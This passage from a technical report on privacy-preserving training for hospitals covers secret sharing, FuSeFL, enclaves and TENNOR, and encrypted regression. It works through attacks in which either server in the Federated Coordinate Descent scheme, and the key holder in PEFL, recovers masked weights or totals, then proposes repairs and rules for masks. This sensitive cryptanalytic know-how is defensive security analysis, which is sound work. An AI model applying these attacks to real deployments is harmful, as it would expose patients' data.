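Each party subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $x$, which gives 11 and 84. They exchange these results and add them to get $x - a$, which is 95. In the same way, they find that $w - b$ is 2. Neither number reveals $x$ or $w$, because $a$ and $b$ mask them. The first party then computes $2 \cdot 60 + 95 \cdot 33 + 20$, which is 75 modulo 100. The second does the same with its own shares and adds $95 \cdot 2$, which gives 53. These new shares add up to 28 modulo 100, the product of 4 and 7. The parties need a fresh triple for every multiplication, since they must not reuse a mask. Xue and colleagues use a similar trick to do slow ciphertext multiplications before training starts.

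The parties can compute ReLU with *function secret sharing*, which splits the function instead of the data. For example, in arithmetic modulo 10, the numbers 5 to 9 can stand for −5 to −1. Adding a mask of 4 hides the value 3, so both parties see 7. Before training, someone wrote a table of ReLU shifted by 4, so that position 7 contains 3, and split it into two random-looking tables. Each party reads position 7 of its own table, and the two entries add up to 3. Real systems replace the long tables with short keys.

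FuSeFL, the scheme in which pairs of clients train together, uses both techniques. Its cloud servers do not train. A round runs as follows:

1. Two servers each hold one share of the global model. The first sends its share to one client of each pair, and the second sends its share to the other.
2. Each client splits its records into two shares, keeps one and sends the other to its partner through the first server.
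3. The pair trains the model on the shares. In serial mode, they train one model on the first client's records and then on the second's. In parallel mode, they train a separate model on each client's records and average them.
4. One client returns its share of the new model to the first server, and its partner returns the other share to the second server. Each server averages the shares it receives.

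Since the first server relays the partners' messages, it should not also produce the Beaver triples. It would then know $a$, and if it could read the messages, it could add $a$ back to $x - a$ to recover the record $x$.

In the protocol as Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini describe it, clients in different pairs can recover a weight by colluding, although they say such collusion is harmless. Suppose a weight is 53 and the servers hold the shares 88 and 65, which add up to 53 modulo 100. Hospital A receives 88 and its partner B receives 65, and in the next pair C receives 88 and D receives 65. If A and D combine their shares, they get 53. The servers can prevent this by changing the shares for every pair. If they add 20 to C's share and subtract 20 from D's, C and D receive 8 and 45, which still add up to 53, but A and D would get 33. A client can also recover the weight by colluding with the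 server that holds the other share, and the two servers can recover it together.

LeNet, a small convolutional network, reached 99.2% accuracy in serial mode and 99.0% in parallel mode on handwritten digits divided among 16 clients. Secret-shared training without federation reached 99.2%. FuSeFL was up to 13.6 times faster than AriaNN-FL, in which the server trains jointly with every client, and up to 9.6 times faster than WW-FL, in which clients upload secret shares of their records to groups of servers that train on them.

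Those speed-ups are for 16,000 clients, which is more than the other schemes' servers can keep up with. Five hospitals would not overload a 16-core server, so they should expect much smaller speed-ups. FuSeFL also needs about twice as much communication time as AriaNN and 32 times as much as WW-FL. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini ran all the parties on one four-core machine connected by a local network, and hospitals in different cities would have slower connections. One of the five hospitals would also have no partner in each round. Hospitals that want to hand over the computation would need something like WW-FL, and would have to rely on its servers not colluding.

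### Training in an enclave

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor works on readable data inside the enclave and encrypts that data when writing it to memory. Intel's version for cloud servers, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine.

The hospitals use *remote attestation* to check that they are sending their records to a genuine enclave running the right program. They first agree on the training program and compute its digital fingerprint. When the program starts, the processor computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. Each hospital checks the signature and confirms that the two fingerprints match, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Attestation does not show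 whether the program has flaws.

Memory encryption hides the contents of memory but not which addresses a program uses. Suppose the program looks up a weight in a table with one row for each diagnosis. If it reads row 17, the provider's system software can see the address and may be able to work out the patient's diagnosis. An *oblivious* program avoids this by using memory in a way that does not depend on the secret data. For example, it can read every row each time and keep the right one without revealing which one it kept.

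*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) applies this to networks with very wide output layers, such as those choosing among hundreds of thousands of labels. To save time, such networks often update only the neurons that respond most strongly to each record, but the choice of neurons reveals something about the record. TENNOR fetches a fixed number of neurons each time, adds dummies and sorts them in a fixed pattern, so the provider cannot tell which ones matter.

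On a network with 325,056 outputs, a batch of 32 records took 26 minutes on 44 processor threads, compared with 208 hours for a general-purpose method of hiding memory accesses. At 26 minutes per batch, a single pass over the 1.8 million training records would take almost three years.

Updating all the neurons in a fixed order would probably be much faster, and the program's memory accesses would not depend on the record. Qu and colleagues measured one part of this calculation, the time needed to read every input feature. For a first layer of about 207 million weights, this took at most 0.07% of the batch time, or about one second. The output layer is a fifth of that size, so a complete training step over all the neurons should take a few seconds, not 26 minutes. Hospitals training an ordinary regression or small network in an enclave can use fixed loops and would not need TENNOR.

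TENNOR also treats the positions of non-zero features as public. In hospital records, these positions could reveal diagnoses, such as a 1 in the HIV column. Reading every feature, zero or not, prevents this leak and adds almost nothing to the running time in the same measurement.

Qu and colleagues assume that the provider controls all software outside the enclave and can watch memory accesses, but cannot obtain the processor's secret keys. They exclude attacks based on timing or power consumption. But a cloud provider owns the machine and can open it. In 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on server enclaves, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment and together affected Intel and AMD products. WireTap and TEE.fail obtained attestation keys, which could let an attacker forge attestations. Intel and AMD replied that these products are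 not designed to withstand attacks requiring physical access.

An enclave can protect hospitals from the provider's system administrators, other customers on the same machine and intruders who get in through software, but not from somebody who can tamper with the hardware. The hospitals' leakage statement should therefore name who has physical access to the machine. If they do not trust the cloud provider with that access, they could put the machine in a data centre that one of them controls.

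### Trust, size and speed

Sander and Eisenbarth say only that Silenzio is many orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, but a rough estimate is possible. Ordinary training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each record, and a single processor core can do at least a billion per second. At that rate, Mihara's 49-minute run would take about two seconds without encryption, and Silenzio's 185-hour run about three thousandths of a second.

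| System | Whom the owners must trust | Largest model timed | Slowdown against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihara's system (CKKS, graphics card) | Whoever holds the key | 6,832 parameters, complete training | About 1,500 times |
| Silenzio (TFHE, ordinary processors) | Whoever holds the key | 1,080 weights, one batch | About 200 million times |
| FuSeFL (secret shares) | The first server, and clients and servers not to collude | Small networks for digit images | Timed only against other protected schemes |
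| TENNOR (enclave) | The processor's manufacturer and anyone with physical access | About 250 million weights, 40 batches | Probably hundreds of times |

With CKKS on a graphics card, the hospitals can train a model with a few thousand weights in hours or days without trusting any server. For a large image model, they would have to choose between an enclave with fixed loops and encrypting only the last layers. A regression needs much less computation than either model, because the cloud can work with one set of totals instead of thousands of training steps.

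## A published regression scheme worked through, and how its noise comes off

Once the hospitals have added up the two sets of totals that a linear regression needs, a laptop can solve for the weights in a fraction of a second, with no training rounds. The hard part is stopping the servers that handle the totals from doing the same.

### Least squares from totals

Suppose hospitals A and B want to predict how many extra days a patient will stay. They record two yes-or-no features, whether the patient arrived as an emergency and whether the patient has diabetes.

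| Hospital | Emergency | Diabetes | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Write $X$ for the table of features, $y$ for the column of outcomes and $w$ for the weights. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, $\sum_i (y_i - \sum_j x_{ij} w_j)^2$. A small increase in $w_k$ changes this sum at the rate $-2\sum_i x_{ik}(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij} w_j)$. At the minimum the rate is zero for every weight, which gives one equation per weight:

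$$G\,w = Q, \qquad G = X^T X, \qquad Q = X^T y .$$

$G$ is the Gram matrix, and $Q$ holds the sum of each feature times the outcome. Both are sums over patients, so each hospital can compute its own part. Hospital A gets $G_A = [[2,1],[1,2]]$ and $Q_A = (4,5)$, and hospital B gets $G_B = [[2,1],[1,1]]$ and $Q_B = (4,3)$. The totals are $G = [[4,2],[2,3]]$ and $Q = (8,8)$. The equations $4w_1 + 2w_2 = 8$ and $2w_1 + 3w_2 = 8$ give $w = (1,2)$, so an emergency adds one day and diabetes adds two. These five patients fit the model exactly. Real patients would not, but the calculation would be the same.

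Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$ to keep the weights small, and the equations become $(G + \lambda I)w = Q$, where $I$ is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Lasso regression instead uses the penalty $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, which sets some weights to exactly zero, dropping those features. Lasso has no such simple formula, but it also needs only $G$ and $Q$ from the records.

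In *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*, Alsulaimawi (2026) proves that ridge regression computed from the owners' summed totals gives the same result as regression on their pooled records, however the records are divided. If an owner drops out, the result is exact for the remaining owners. In a simulation with 20 clients, 500 records each and 100 features, the squared error was 0.0100 with both the totals and pooled training, and 0.0102 with federated averaging after 500 rounds. With $d$ features, each client uploads $d(d+1)/2 + d$ numbers once. This takes less traffic than federated averaging if averaging needs more than $(d+5)/4$ rounds, which means at least 4 rounds for 10 features and 27 for 100. With thousands of features, the Gram matrix becomes the larger burden.

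Neural networks can use the same totals. Clients can run a public, pretrained network on their records and fit only the last layer by least squares, as in several federated methods that *VAFL* (2026) lists. *DeepAFL* (2026) builds a deeper model in the same way, one layer at a time. For each layer, the clients compute two matrices of summed products, and the server derives the same weights it would get from pooled data. The server therefore holds the weights of every layer.

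Some statistical software used in medical research, such as the R tools DataSHIELD and distcomp, also sends its totals in readable form. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, the aggregating party in these two tools sees each site's summaries, and the sites rely on contracts and operating rules for privacy.

Nikolaenko, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression on Hundreds of Millions of Records*, introduced the two servers, an evaluator and a key holder, that most encrypted regression schemes now use. The evaluator computes encrypted totals, and the key holder prepares a *garbled circuit*, a program encrypted gate by gate. The evaluator can run the circuit without seeing the numbers inside it. The circuit decrypts the totals, solves for the weights and outputs only those. A regression on 100 million records with 20 features took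 8.75 hours. The evaluator is meant to receive the weights, so the design does not suit hospitals that want to keep their model from the cloud.

### Federated Coordinate Descent, message by message

Leng and colleagues keep the two servers, drop the garbled circuit and try to hide the weights from both servers. In their scheme, Federated Coordinate Descent (FCD), the evaluator works on decrypted totals to which the key holder has added noise. The formulas below follow the version of the paper last revised on 16 October 2022, with simpler symbols. $D$ is the diagonal of $G$, and $S$ is $G$ with zeros on its diagonal, so $G = S + D$. In the example, $D$ has diagonal entries 4 and 3, and $S = [[0,2],[2,0]]$.

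1. The key holder creates a Paillier key pair and draws a random vector $r$ with one entry per weight. It sends the public key to everybody and $r$ to the owners only.
2. Each owner computes its own parts of $Q$, $S$ and $D$, and also its part of $Sr$. It encrypts every entry and uploads the ciphertexts. With them it sends a starting guess for the weights, readable but with $r$ added.
3. The evaluator adds up the ciphertexts. It then multiplies each encrypted entry of $S$ by a random number $\xi_{kj}$ of its own, so that the key holder will not see the true $S$, and passes everything on.
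4. The key holder decrypts $Q$, $D$, $Sr$ and the disguised $S$. It computes two vectors, $Q' = Q + 2Sr$ and $R' = (S - D)r$, and returns them to the evaluator along with $D$ and the disguised $S$.
5. The evaluator divides out its multipliers to get $S$ and solves for the weights by coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and holds the others fixed:

$$\hat w_k \leftarrow \frac{Q'_k - R'_k - \sum_j S_{kj}\hat w_j}{D_k}.$$

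6. The evaluator sends the result $\hat w$ to the owners, who subtract $r$.

The updates stop changing when $S\hat w + D\hat w = Q' - R'$. The right-hand side is $Q + 2Sr - Sr + Dr$, which simplifies to $Q + Gr$. So $G\hat w = Q + Gr$, and the solution is $\hat w = w + r$, as Leng and colleagues prove.

With $r = (5,-3)$, the product $Sr$ is $(-6, 10)$. The key holder returns

$$Q' = (8 - 12,\; 8 + 20) = (-4, 28), \qquad R' = (-6 - 20,\; 10 + 9) = (-26, 19).$$

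The evaluator subtracts one from the other and gets $(22, 9)$. Starting from zero, it sets $\hat w_1 = 22/4 = 5.5$ and then $\hat w_2 = (9 - 2 \cdot 5.5)/3 \approx -0.67$. The next pass gives 5.83 and −0.89, and the values converge to $(6,-1)$. The owners subtract $(5,-3)$ and recover $(1,2)$.

### Accuracy and traffic

Leng and colleagues tested FCD on three public datasets. They held back a fifth of the records for testing, ran 1,000 iterations and used a penalty of $\lambda = 5$ for ridge and lasso. The table shows the mean absolute error, with FCD first and pooled training second.

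| Dataset | Features | Records | Linear | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 442 | 0.4904 / 0.4908 | 0.5767 / 0.5766 | 0.4987 / 0.4987 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 506 | 0.3783 / 0.3780 | 0.3315 / 0.3490 | 0.3805 / 0.3805 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 8 | 4,177 | 0.5906 / 0.5904 | 0.4420 / 0.4425 | 0.5922 / 0.5922 |

FCD converged within 20 iterations. During the first few, its error was higher than that of pooled training. Leng and colleagues attribute this to the division of the data among owners, but that cannot be the reason, because the totals are the same however the records are divided. A likelier reason is that they trained the pooled models by gradient descent, which takes different steps toward the solution.

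Each owner uploads only once, so traffic is small. With $n$ features, an owner sends $n^2 + 3n$ ciphertexts, each twice as long as the key. For 10 features, that is 130 ciphertexts. Five owners send one batch each and the evaluator forwards one more, making six batches. With the 1,024-bit keys used in the experiments, a ciphertext takes 256 bytes and the six batches take 199,680 bytes. The key holder's reply adds 130 ordinary numbers, or about a kilobyte, bringing the total to 0.2 megabytes. Adding a constant term to the model raises this to 0.24 megabytes.

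PrivFL, the earlier scheme that Leng and colleagues use for comparison, sends encrypted data in every iteration. By their formulas, it needs more traffic than FCD after 13 iterations at this size.

Hospitals should plan for longer keys. The table from the American standards agency NIST in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* lists a 1,024-bit key as legacy and rates it at 80 bits of security, meaning an attacker needs about $2^{80}$ steps to break it. A 3,072-bit key gives 128 bits of security. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces the NIST schedule, which already disallows anything below 112 bits of security for protecting new data and will also disallow 112 bits from 2031. The same exchange takes 0.6 megabytes with a 3,072-bit key, so traffic is no reason to use the shorter key.

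### The evaluator can remove the noise

We derived the attack in this section for this report. It uses only the messages listed above, and readers can check it by hand.

The evaluator ends the protocol with $S$ and $D$ in readable form, since it needs both to run coordinate descent. It also holds $R'$, which is $(S - D)r$. The only unknown in that equation is $r$. In the example,

$$-4r_1 + 2r_2 = -26, \qquad 2r_1 - 3r_2 = 19 .$$

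Adding twice the second equation to the first gives $-4r_2 = 12$, so $r_2 = -3$, and then $r_1 = 5$. The evaluator subtracts $(5,-3)$ from its result, $(6,-1)$, to get the true weights, $(1,2)$. It can also compute $Q = Q' - 2Sr = (8,8)$, so it knows every total. With ten features, it solves ten equations in ten unknowns, which takes well under a second.

This attack follows the protocol exactly and needs nobody's help, so it falls inside the threat model of Leng and colleagues.

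The evaluator fails to recover $r$ only when $S - D$ has no inverse. With two weights, $S - D$ has the same determinant as $G$, so it has an inverse whenever the regression has a unique answer. With three or more weights there are exceptions, such as three standardised features in which every pair has a correlation of exactly 0.5. The evaluator could then work out $r$ only up to a constant added to all three entries. Real totals will almost never meet such a condition exactly, and the hospitals could not rely on it to hide $r$.

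Even this calculation is unnecessary if the owners start from a guess of zero, as programs often do, because the "guess plus noise" they send in readable form is then $r$ itself. Coordinate descent reaches the same answer from any starting point, so the owners don't need to send a guess.

The security analysis missed the flaw because Leng and colleagues prove that the evaluator can compute $w + r$ from its messages, and then conclude that it can compute nothing else. The proof shows that the scheme is correct, but it doesn't rule out the evaluator computing more from the same messages.

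The comparison test for leakage statements exposes the problem at once. Suppose the evaluator may learn $G$ and $w + r$, and take two cases that agree on both:

| | True weights | Noise $r$ | Evaluator's result | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (1, 2) | (5, −3) | (6, −1) | (−26, 19) |
| Case 2 | (6, −1) | (0, 0) | (6, −1) | (0, 0) |

The permitted knowledge is the same, but $R'$ differs, so no simulator could produce the right $R'$ from $G$ and $(6,-1)$ alone. The messages must therefore contain more information, namely $r$.

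### What the key holder can work out

The key holder should not learn the weights either, and it starts with even more information. It decrypts $Q$, $D$ and $Sr$ exactly, and it knows $r$ because it drew $r$ itself. It lacks only $S$, which it sees multiplied by the evaluator's random numbers.

For a small model, $Sr$ and $r$ are enough to fill this gap. With two weights, $S$ has one unknown entry $s$, and $Sr = (s r_2, s r_1)$. The key holder reads $-3s = -6$ and has $s = 2$. It then knows all of $G$ and solves $Gw = Q$ for the true weights. With three weights there are three unknown entries and three equations:

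$$s_{12}r_2 + s_{13}r_3 = a, \qquad s_{12}r_1 + s_{23}r_3 = b, \qquad s_{13}r_1 + s_{23}r_2 = c,$$

where $(a,b,c)$ is the decrypted $Sr$. The determinant of this system is $-2r_1r_2r_3$, so it has a unique solution whenever all three noise values differ from zero. The multipliers play no part in this, and better ones would not help. From four weights on, the equations no longer determine $S$ by themselves. Four weights mean six unknown entries and four equations, and eleven weights mean 55 unknowns and eleven equations.

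For larger models the secrecy of $S$ depends on the multipliers. Leng and colleagues recommend values between 0 and 0.2 or between 1.02 and 1.1. A multiplier from the upper range changes the entry by only 2% to 10%. If the key holder divides what it sees by 1.06, the middle of that range, every estimate is within 4% of the true value. Suppose the evaluator drew 1.03 in the example, so that the key holder sees 2.06 instead of 2. Dividing by 1.06 gives 1.943, and solving with that value gives the weights $(1.03, 2.00)$ instead of $(1, 2)$. When features are strongly correlated, a 4% error in the totals can distort the weights much more.

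The key holder can do better, because $S$ is symmetric. The entry for emergency and diabetes appears twice, once in each row, and the evaluator draws a separate multiplier for each. If these are 1.03 and 1.09, the key holder sees 2.06 and 2.18. Both multipliers must lie between 1.02 and 1.1, so the true value must lie between 2.18/1.1 and 2.06/1.02, or 1.98 and 2.02.

Paillier encryption leaks more, because it works only on whole numbers. The evaluator has to represent 1.03 and 1.09 as 103 and 109, so the decrypted values are 206 and 218. Their greatest common divisor is 2, which is the exact entry. In general, the greatest common divisor is the true entry times any factor that the two multipliers share. Two large random whole numbers share no factor about 61% of the time. When they do share a small one, the key holder can use the 4% estimate to tell which factor to divide out. This works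 for a model of any size, and it usually gives the exact entry even for multipliers between 0 and 0.2. Multipliers of any size also leave zeros as zeros, so the key holder can see which pairs of features never occur together.

The key holder can therefore compute the weights as well. Either server can break the scheme without colluding with the other.

Even the owners' individual totals stay hidden only if the key holder cannot intercept uploads on their way to the evaluator, because it could decrypt them. Nikolaenko and colleagues require a secure channel between users and evaluator, and the hospitals should use one too.

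### Why a large prediction error proves nothing

Leng and colleagues chose their noise by experiment. They ran the regression on the shellfish data with the disguised $S$ in place of the true one and measured the resulting model's prediction error. The error was 0.71 without the disguise, about $10^{13}$ with a multiplier of 1.02, and about $10^{70}$ with a multiplier of 1.1. They took the large errors as a sign of strong protection.

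The experiment measures what an attacker gets by feeding the disguised numbers into the ordinary training program without trying to correct them. The enormous errors come from the program, not from a lack of information. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99, whose true weights are both 1, so that $G = [[1, 0.99],[0.99, 1]]$ and $Q = (1.99, 1.99)$. A multiplier of 1.05 turns 0.99 into 1.0395. Coordinate descent then multiplies its error by $1.0395^2$, or 1.08, in every pass, and after 50 passes from zero the weights are about 46 and −46. But an attacker who solves the same two equations directly, without undoing the multiplier, gets $1.99/2.0395$, or 0.976, for both weights.

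Each Abalone record holds several size and weight measurements of the same animal. These tend to rise and fall together, so a similar divergence probably explains the extremely large errors. Dividing by 1.06 beforehand would have reduced these errors too.

The test of $r$ has the same weakness. Leng and colleagues increased each entry of $r$ from 0 to 5, found that the noisy model's error rose almost linearly, and recommended values of 2 or more. An evaluator that solves for $r$ subtracts it exactly, however large it is.

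They also claim a theoretical lower bound on the key holder's error. If every multiplier differs from 1 by at least $\epsilon$, the key holder's estimate of weight $k$ is supposed to be wrong by at least $\epsilon \sum_j |S_{kj}w_j / D_k|$. The proof assumes that the key holder uses the disguised $S$ unchanged, so it would not cover one that divides by 1.06 or looks for common divisors. It also fails for the key holder it does cover, because it replaces the absolute value of a sum with the sum of the absolute values, and positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose two of the products $S_{kj}w_j$ are 6 and −6, the others are zero, and both multipliers are 1.05. The errors are −0.3 and +0.3, which add up to zero, while the claimed minimum is $0.6/D_k$.

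A test that attacks a scheme should at least give the attacker every message the real server receives, the published range of the noise and a free choice of method. Even if that attack fails, a stronger one might succeed, just as newer methods have outperformed earlier gradient attacks.

### Ridge regression keeps part of the noise

For ridge regression, Leng and colleagues have the evaluator divide by $D_k + \lambda$ instead of $D_k$ and leave the rest of the protocol unchanged. The evaluator then solves $(G + \lambda I)\hat w = Q + Gr$. The noise in $\hat w$ is no longer $r$ but

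$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1} G r = r - \lambda (G + \lambda I)^{-1} r .$$

When the owners subtract $r$, an error of $-\lambda (G + \lambda I)^{-1} r$ remains in their weights.

With $\lambda = 1$, the correct ridge weights in the example are $(1, 1.5)$. The evaluator solves $5\hat w_1 + 2\hat w_2 = 22$ and $2\hat w_1 + 4\hat w_2 = 9$ and gets $(4.375, 0.0625)$. The owners subtract $(5,-3)$ and get $(-0.625, 3.0625)$, so their model now predicts that an emergency admission shortens the stay.

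This error would be smaller in practice than in the five-patient example. When the totals in $G$ are around 400, a penalty of 5 leaves about 1.2% of the noise (5/405). The leftover noise is larger when features are nearly duplicates of each other, and analysts often choose ridge regression in that case. It also grows in proportion to $r$, so owners who follow the advice to use large noise get a worse model.

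In the experiments, the only sizeable difference between FCD and pooled training is in ridge regression on the Boston data, where FCD happened to do better (0.3315 against 0.3490). The leftover noise or the different training algorithm could explain the difference.

### Lasso comparisons reveal which weights are zero

Lasso regression is the main reason Leng and colleagues chose coordinate descent, since ordinary gradient descent cannot handle its penalty. For each weight, the evaluator needs the value $P_k = Q_k - \sum_j S_{kj}w_j$, the part of the total that the other weights do not explain. The update depends on how $P_k$ compares with the threshold $\lambda/2$:

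- If $P_k$ is above $\lambda/2$, the new weight is $(P_k - \lambda/2)/D_k$.
- If $P_k$ is below $-\lambda/2$, the new weight is $(P_k + \lambda/2)/D_k$.
- Otherwise the new weight is zero.

The evaluator has the noisy value $P'_k = P_k + D_k r_k$ rather than $P_k$ itself. Leng and colleagues therefore add a secure comparison, in which the servers compare $P_k$ with the two thresholds without revealing it. By their formula, this adds about 0.1 megabytes for 10 features and 20 iterations with 1,024-bit keys.

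The evaluator needs each comparison's result to choose the right formula, so it would learn which weights are positive, negative or zero even if the noise were secure. In a medical model, this reveals to the cloud which risk factors the hospitals found useful and the direction of each one's effect, information a competitor might want.

The comparisons also leak the noise. Suppose $D_k = 4$, $r_k = 5$ and $\lambda = 2$, so the thresholds are 1 and −1. In one pass the evaluator has $P'_k = 23$ and learns that $P_k = 23 - 4r_k$ is above 1, so $r_k$ is below 5.5. In a later pass it has $P'_k = 20.6$ and learns that $P_k$ lies between the thresholds, so $r_k$ is between 4.9 and 5.4. A result of "zero" always confines $r_k$ to an interval of width $\lambda/D_k$. For a standardised feature in 350 records, $D_k$ is about 350, so a penalty of 5 gives an interval only 0.014 wide. If a weight is zero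 in an early pass and becomes positive later, the evaluator can subtract this estimate of $r_k$ to find the final weight to within 0.014.

The printed scheme is also incomplete for weights of zero. The evaluator should then set $\hat w_k = r_k$, so that the owners get zero after subtracting $r_k$, but it isn't supposed to know $r_k$. If it sets $\hat w_k = 0$, the owners end up with $-r_k$. The proof of correctness covers only the two cases with non-zero weights. The lasso results in the experiments still match pooled training to five decimal places. Either a penalty of 5 left no weight at zero, or the test program handled zeros by a rule that the paper omits.

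Akavia, Galili and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Feature Selection for Sparse Linear Regression*, shuffle the features to hide which ones are discarded. Their two servers each contribute a secret random order and rearrange the encrypted totals by the combined order, which neither knows. The servers then fit a ridge regression on the encrypted totals, rank the shuffled features by weight, remove the lowest and repeat. One server sees that, say, feature 17 drops out, but not whether that is age or blood pressure. Selecting 8 of 40 genes from 781 samples took just under a day and 134 gigabytes of memory. At the end a server decrypts the finished model, so the shuffling protects only the selection process. Akavia and colleagues also built attacks against simplified versions of their protocol to show that each protection was necessary.

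Hospitals can avoid the comparisons by running the lasso themselves. The cloud needs to return only the totals, and the remaining work is light enough for a laptop. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* describes another arrangement, for a lasso version of survival analysis. In each round, every site solves a penalised problem on its own readable data, and the sites then move towards a common set of weights. Only this last step needs encryption, because it is a sum over sites.

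### Returning one vector instead of two

The evaluator's formula uses only the difference $Q' - R' = Q + Gr$, so the key holder should return this one vector instead of $Q'$ and $R'$. It can compute the vector from what it already decrypts, as $Q + Sr + Dr$. In the example it sends $(8 - 6 + 20,\; 8 + 10 - 9) = (22, 9)$, and the evaluator gets $(6,-1)$ as before.

The vector $(22, 9)$ no longer determines the weights. Weights of $(3,3)$ with noise $(3,-4)$ would give the evaluator the same vector, as would any other weights with matching noise. A simulator given $G$ and the permitted result $(6,-1)$ can also produce the vector by multiplying the two.

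For ridge regression, the key holder also adds $\lambda r$, so the evaluator solves $(G + \lambda I)\hat w = Q + Gr + \lambda r$. The right-hand side equals $Q + (G + \lambda I)r$, so the solution is exactly the ridge weights plus $r$. With $\lambda = 1$, the key holder sends $(22 + 5,\; 9 - 3) = (27, 6)$, the evaluator gets $(6, -1.5)$, and the owners subtract $r$ to recover $(1, 1.5)$.

For lasso, the evaluator can solve the unpenalised regression and return $w + r$ together with $G$. The owners subtract $r$, compute $Q = Gw$ and run the lasso on their own machines. They therefore learn the totals $G$ and $Q$ as well as the weights, which rules out groups of two, because each owner could subtract its own contribution to find the other's.

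How well $r$ hides the weights depends on its range. If the evaluator knows that every entry of $r$ lies between 2 and 5, a result of 6 means the true weight lies between 1 and 4. As with any mask, the owners need a fresh $r$ for each regression.

### Closing the key holder's side

The single vector protects the weights only from the evaluator. The key holder still knows $r$, $Q$, $D$ and $Sr$, and can still attack the disguised $S$. Two further changes prevent this:

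- The owners choose $r$ themselves and keep it from the key holder, for example by generating it from a shared secret. Each owner adds the noise before encrypting and uploads its parts of $G$ and of $Q + Gr$. The key holder then has neither $r$ nor $Sr$.
- The evaluator hides the totals by adding a random number to each instead of multiplying. It draws a new number for every entry, covering the whole range of the encryption, and subtracts it when the decrypted value comes back.

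The key holder now sees only uniformly random numbers. For ridge regression, someone has to add $\lambda r$ exactly once. Each owner can upload an encrypted copy, and the evaluator adds only the first to arrive, so no single dropout spoils the result.

| | Evaluator can compute | Key holder can compute |
|---|---|---|
| FCD as printed | $G$, $Q$ and the true weights | $Q$, $D$ and, for small models or weak multipliers, the true weights |
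| One vector returned | $G$ and $w + r$ | The same as before |
| One vector, noise from the owners, added masks | $G$ and $w + r$ | Only the number of features |

The repaired protocol also needs less traffic. Because $G$ is symmetric, each owner uploads the entry for every pair of features only once. For 10 features without a penalty, each owner sends 65 ciphertexts instead of 130. With five owners and 3,072-bit keys, the whole exchange takes about 0.3 megabytes.

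The repair does not protect against disloyal owners or colluding servers. The evaluator also sees $G$, which in this example counts four emergencies, three patients with diabetes and two with both. Such counts can sometimes expose individual patients, so hospitals that don't want the cloud to have them need a mask that hides $G$ as well.

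## Building masks that hold

The repaired regression still reveals the Gram matrix $G$ to the evaluator, and hiding $G$ too requires a different kind of mask. Many published masks have failed, including those in Leng and colleagues' regression scheme, so a new mask needs to be checked against the known ways that masks fail.

### What to check

Every masked value needs its own random number. Adding the same number to two values reveals their difference, as in the earlier example where hospital A added 57 to both 12 and 15. If the server can also guess one of the values, perhaps a weight that must be zero because the feature is very rare, it can work out the mask and the other value. The hospitals can generate all the masks from a short seed, as in pairwise masking, provided they never use the same output twice.

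Each party must also receive no more equations than there are masks unknown to it, counting every message in the protocol. Suppose A masks the value 12 with 57, working modulo 100, and sends 12 + 57 = 69, then later 12 + 2 · 57 = 26. Neither message alone reveals the 12. Together they give two equations with one mask, so the recipient can compute 2 · 69 − 26 = 112, which is 12 modulo 100. The evaluator in Leng and colleagues' scheme can solve for the noise in much the same way.

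A scheme can have as many masks as messages and still be unsafe. If the server receives $x + r$, $y + r$ and $z + s + t$, there are three masks for three messages, but the server can subtract the second message from the first to get $x - y$. A reviewer should therefore check whether any combination of messages cancels the masks and reveals something the recipient isn't allowed to know.

Masks should be drawn uniformly from a finite range, with addition that wraps around. Suppose that in each round A adds fresh, ordinary random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to a weight that stays near 12 throughout training. After 400 rounds, the average of A's messages is within about 1 of the true weight, since 20/√400 = 1. With fresh uniform masks modulo 100, the average of the messages carries no information about the weight.

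Software can easily draw masks unevenly. If a programmer takes a random byte, from 0 to 255, modulo 100, three byte values produce each mask from 0 to 55, but only two produce each mask from 56 to 99. Small masks are then more common, which gives the server a slight hint about the values they hide. Drawing again whenever the byte is 200 or more fixes this.

Multiplying a value by a random number hides less than adding one. If the weights 0, −3 and 5 are multiplied by 4, 7 and 2, the products are 0, −21 and 10, so the cloud can see which feature has no effect on the prediction and which one lowers it. Working modulo 101 hides the sign by turning −21 into 80, but the zero remains visible. Multiplying a whole table by a random table avoids this problem, because every entry of the result mixes a full row of the original.

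### Schemes that reused their noise

Masking updates prevents the server from spotting harmful ones. Several schemes try to restore this ability by having two servers compare each masked update with a reference and discard the outliers. The comparison is easiest if the same noise masks both the update and the reference, but this shortcut has broken one scheme after another.

In PEFL (Liu et al., 2021), the evaluator adds random numbers to the encrypted updates, and the key holder decrypts and compares them. Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024) showed in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"* that, to find the median for a weight, the key holder receives every hospital's value with the same random number added. If the values are 12, 30 and 25 and the random number is 57, it receives 69, 87 and 82. It returns the median, 82, and the evaluator subtracts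 57 to get 25. Adding a different random number to each value could give the wrong median, so the evaluator has to use the same one for every hospital, and the key holder learns the differences between the hospitals' values for every weight.

PEFL then measures how closely each hospital's update follows the medians. To do this, the evaluator multiplies all of a hospital's values by one random factor. In the last step, it adds one random number to all of the original values. Suppose two of hospital A's values are 4 and 10, the factor is 3 and the added number is 50. The key holder receives 12 and 30 from the multiplication and 54 and 60 from the addition. The gap between the values is 18 after multiplying and 6 after adding, so the factor must be 18/6 = 3 and the values 4 and 10. The key holder can do this for every hospital without help.

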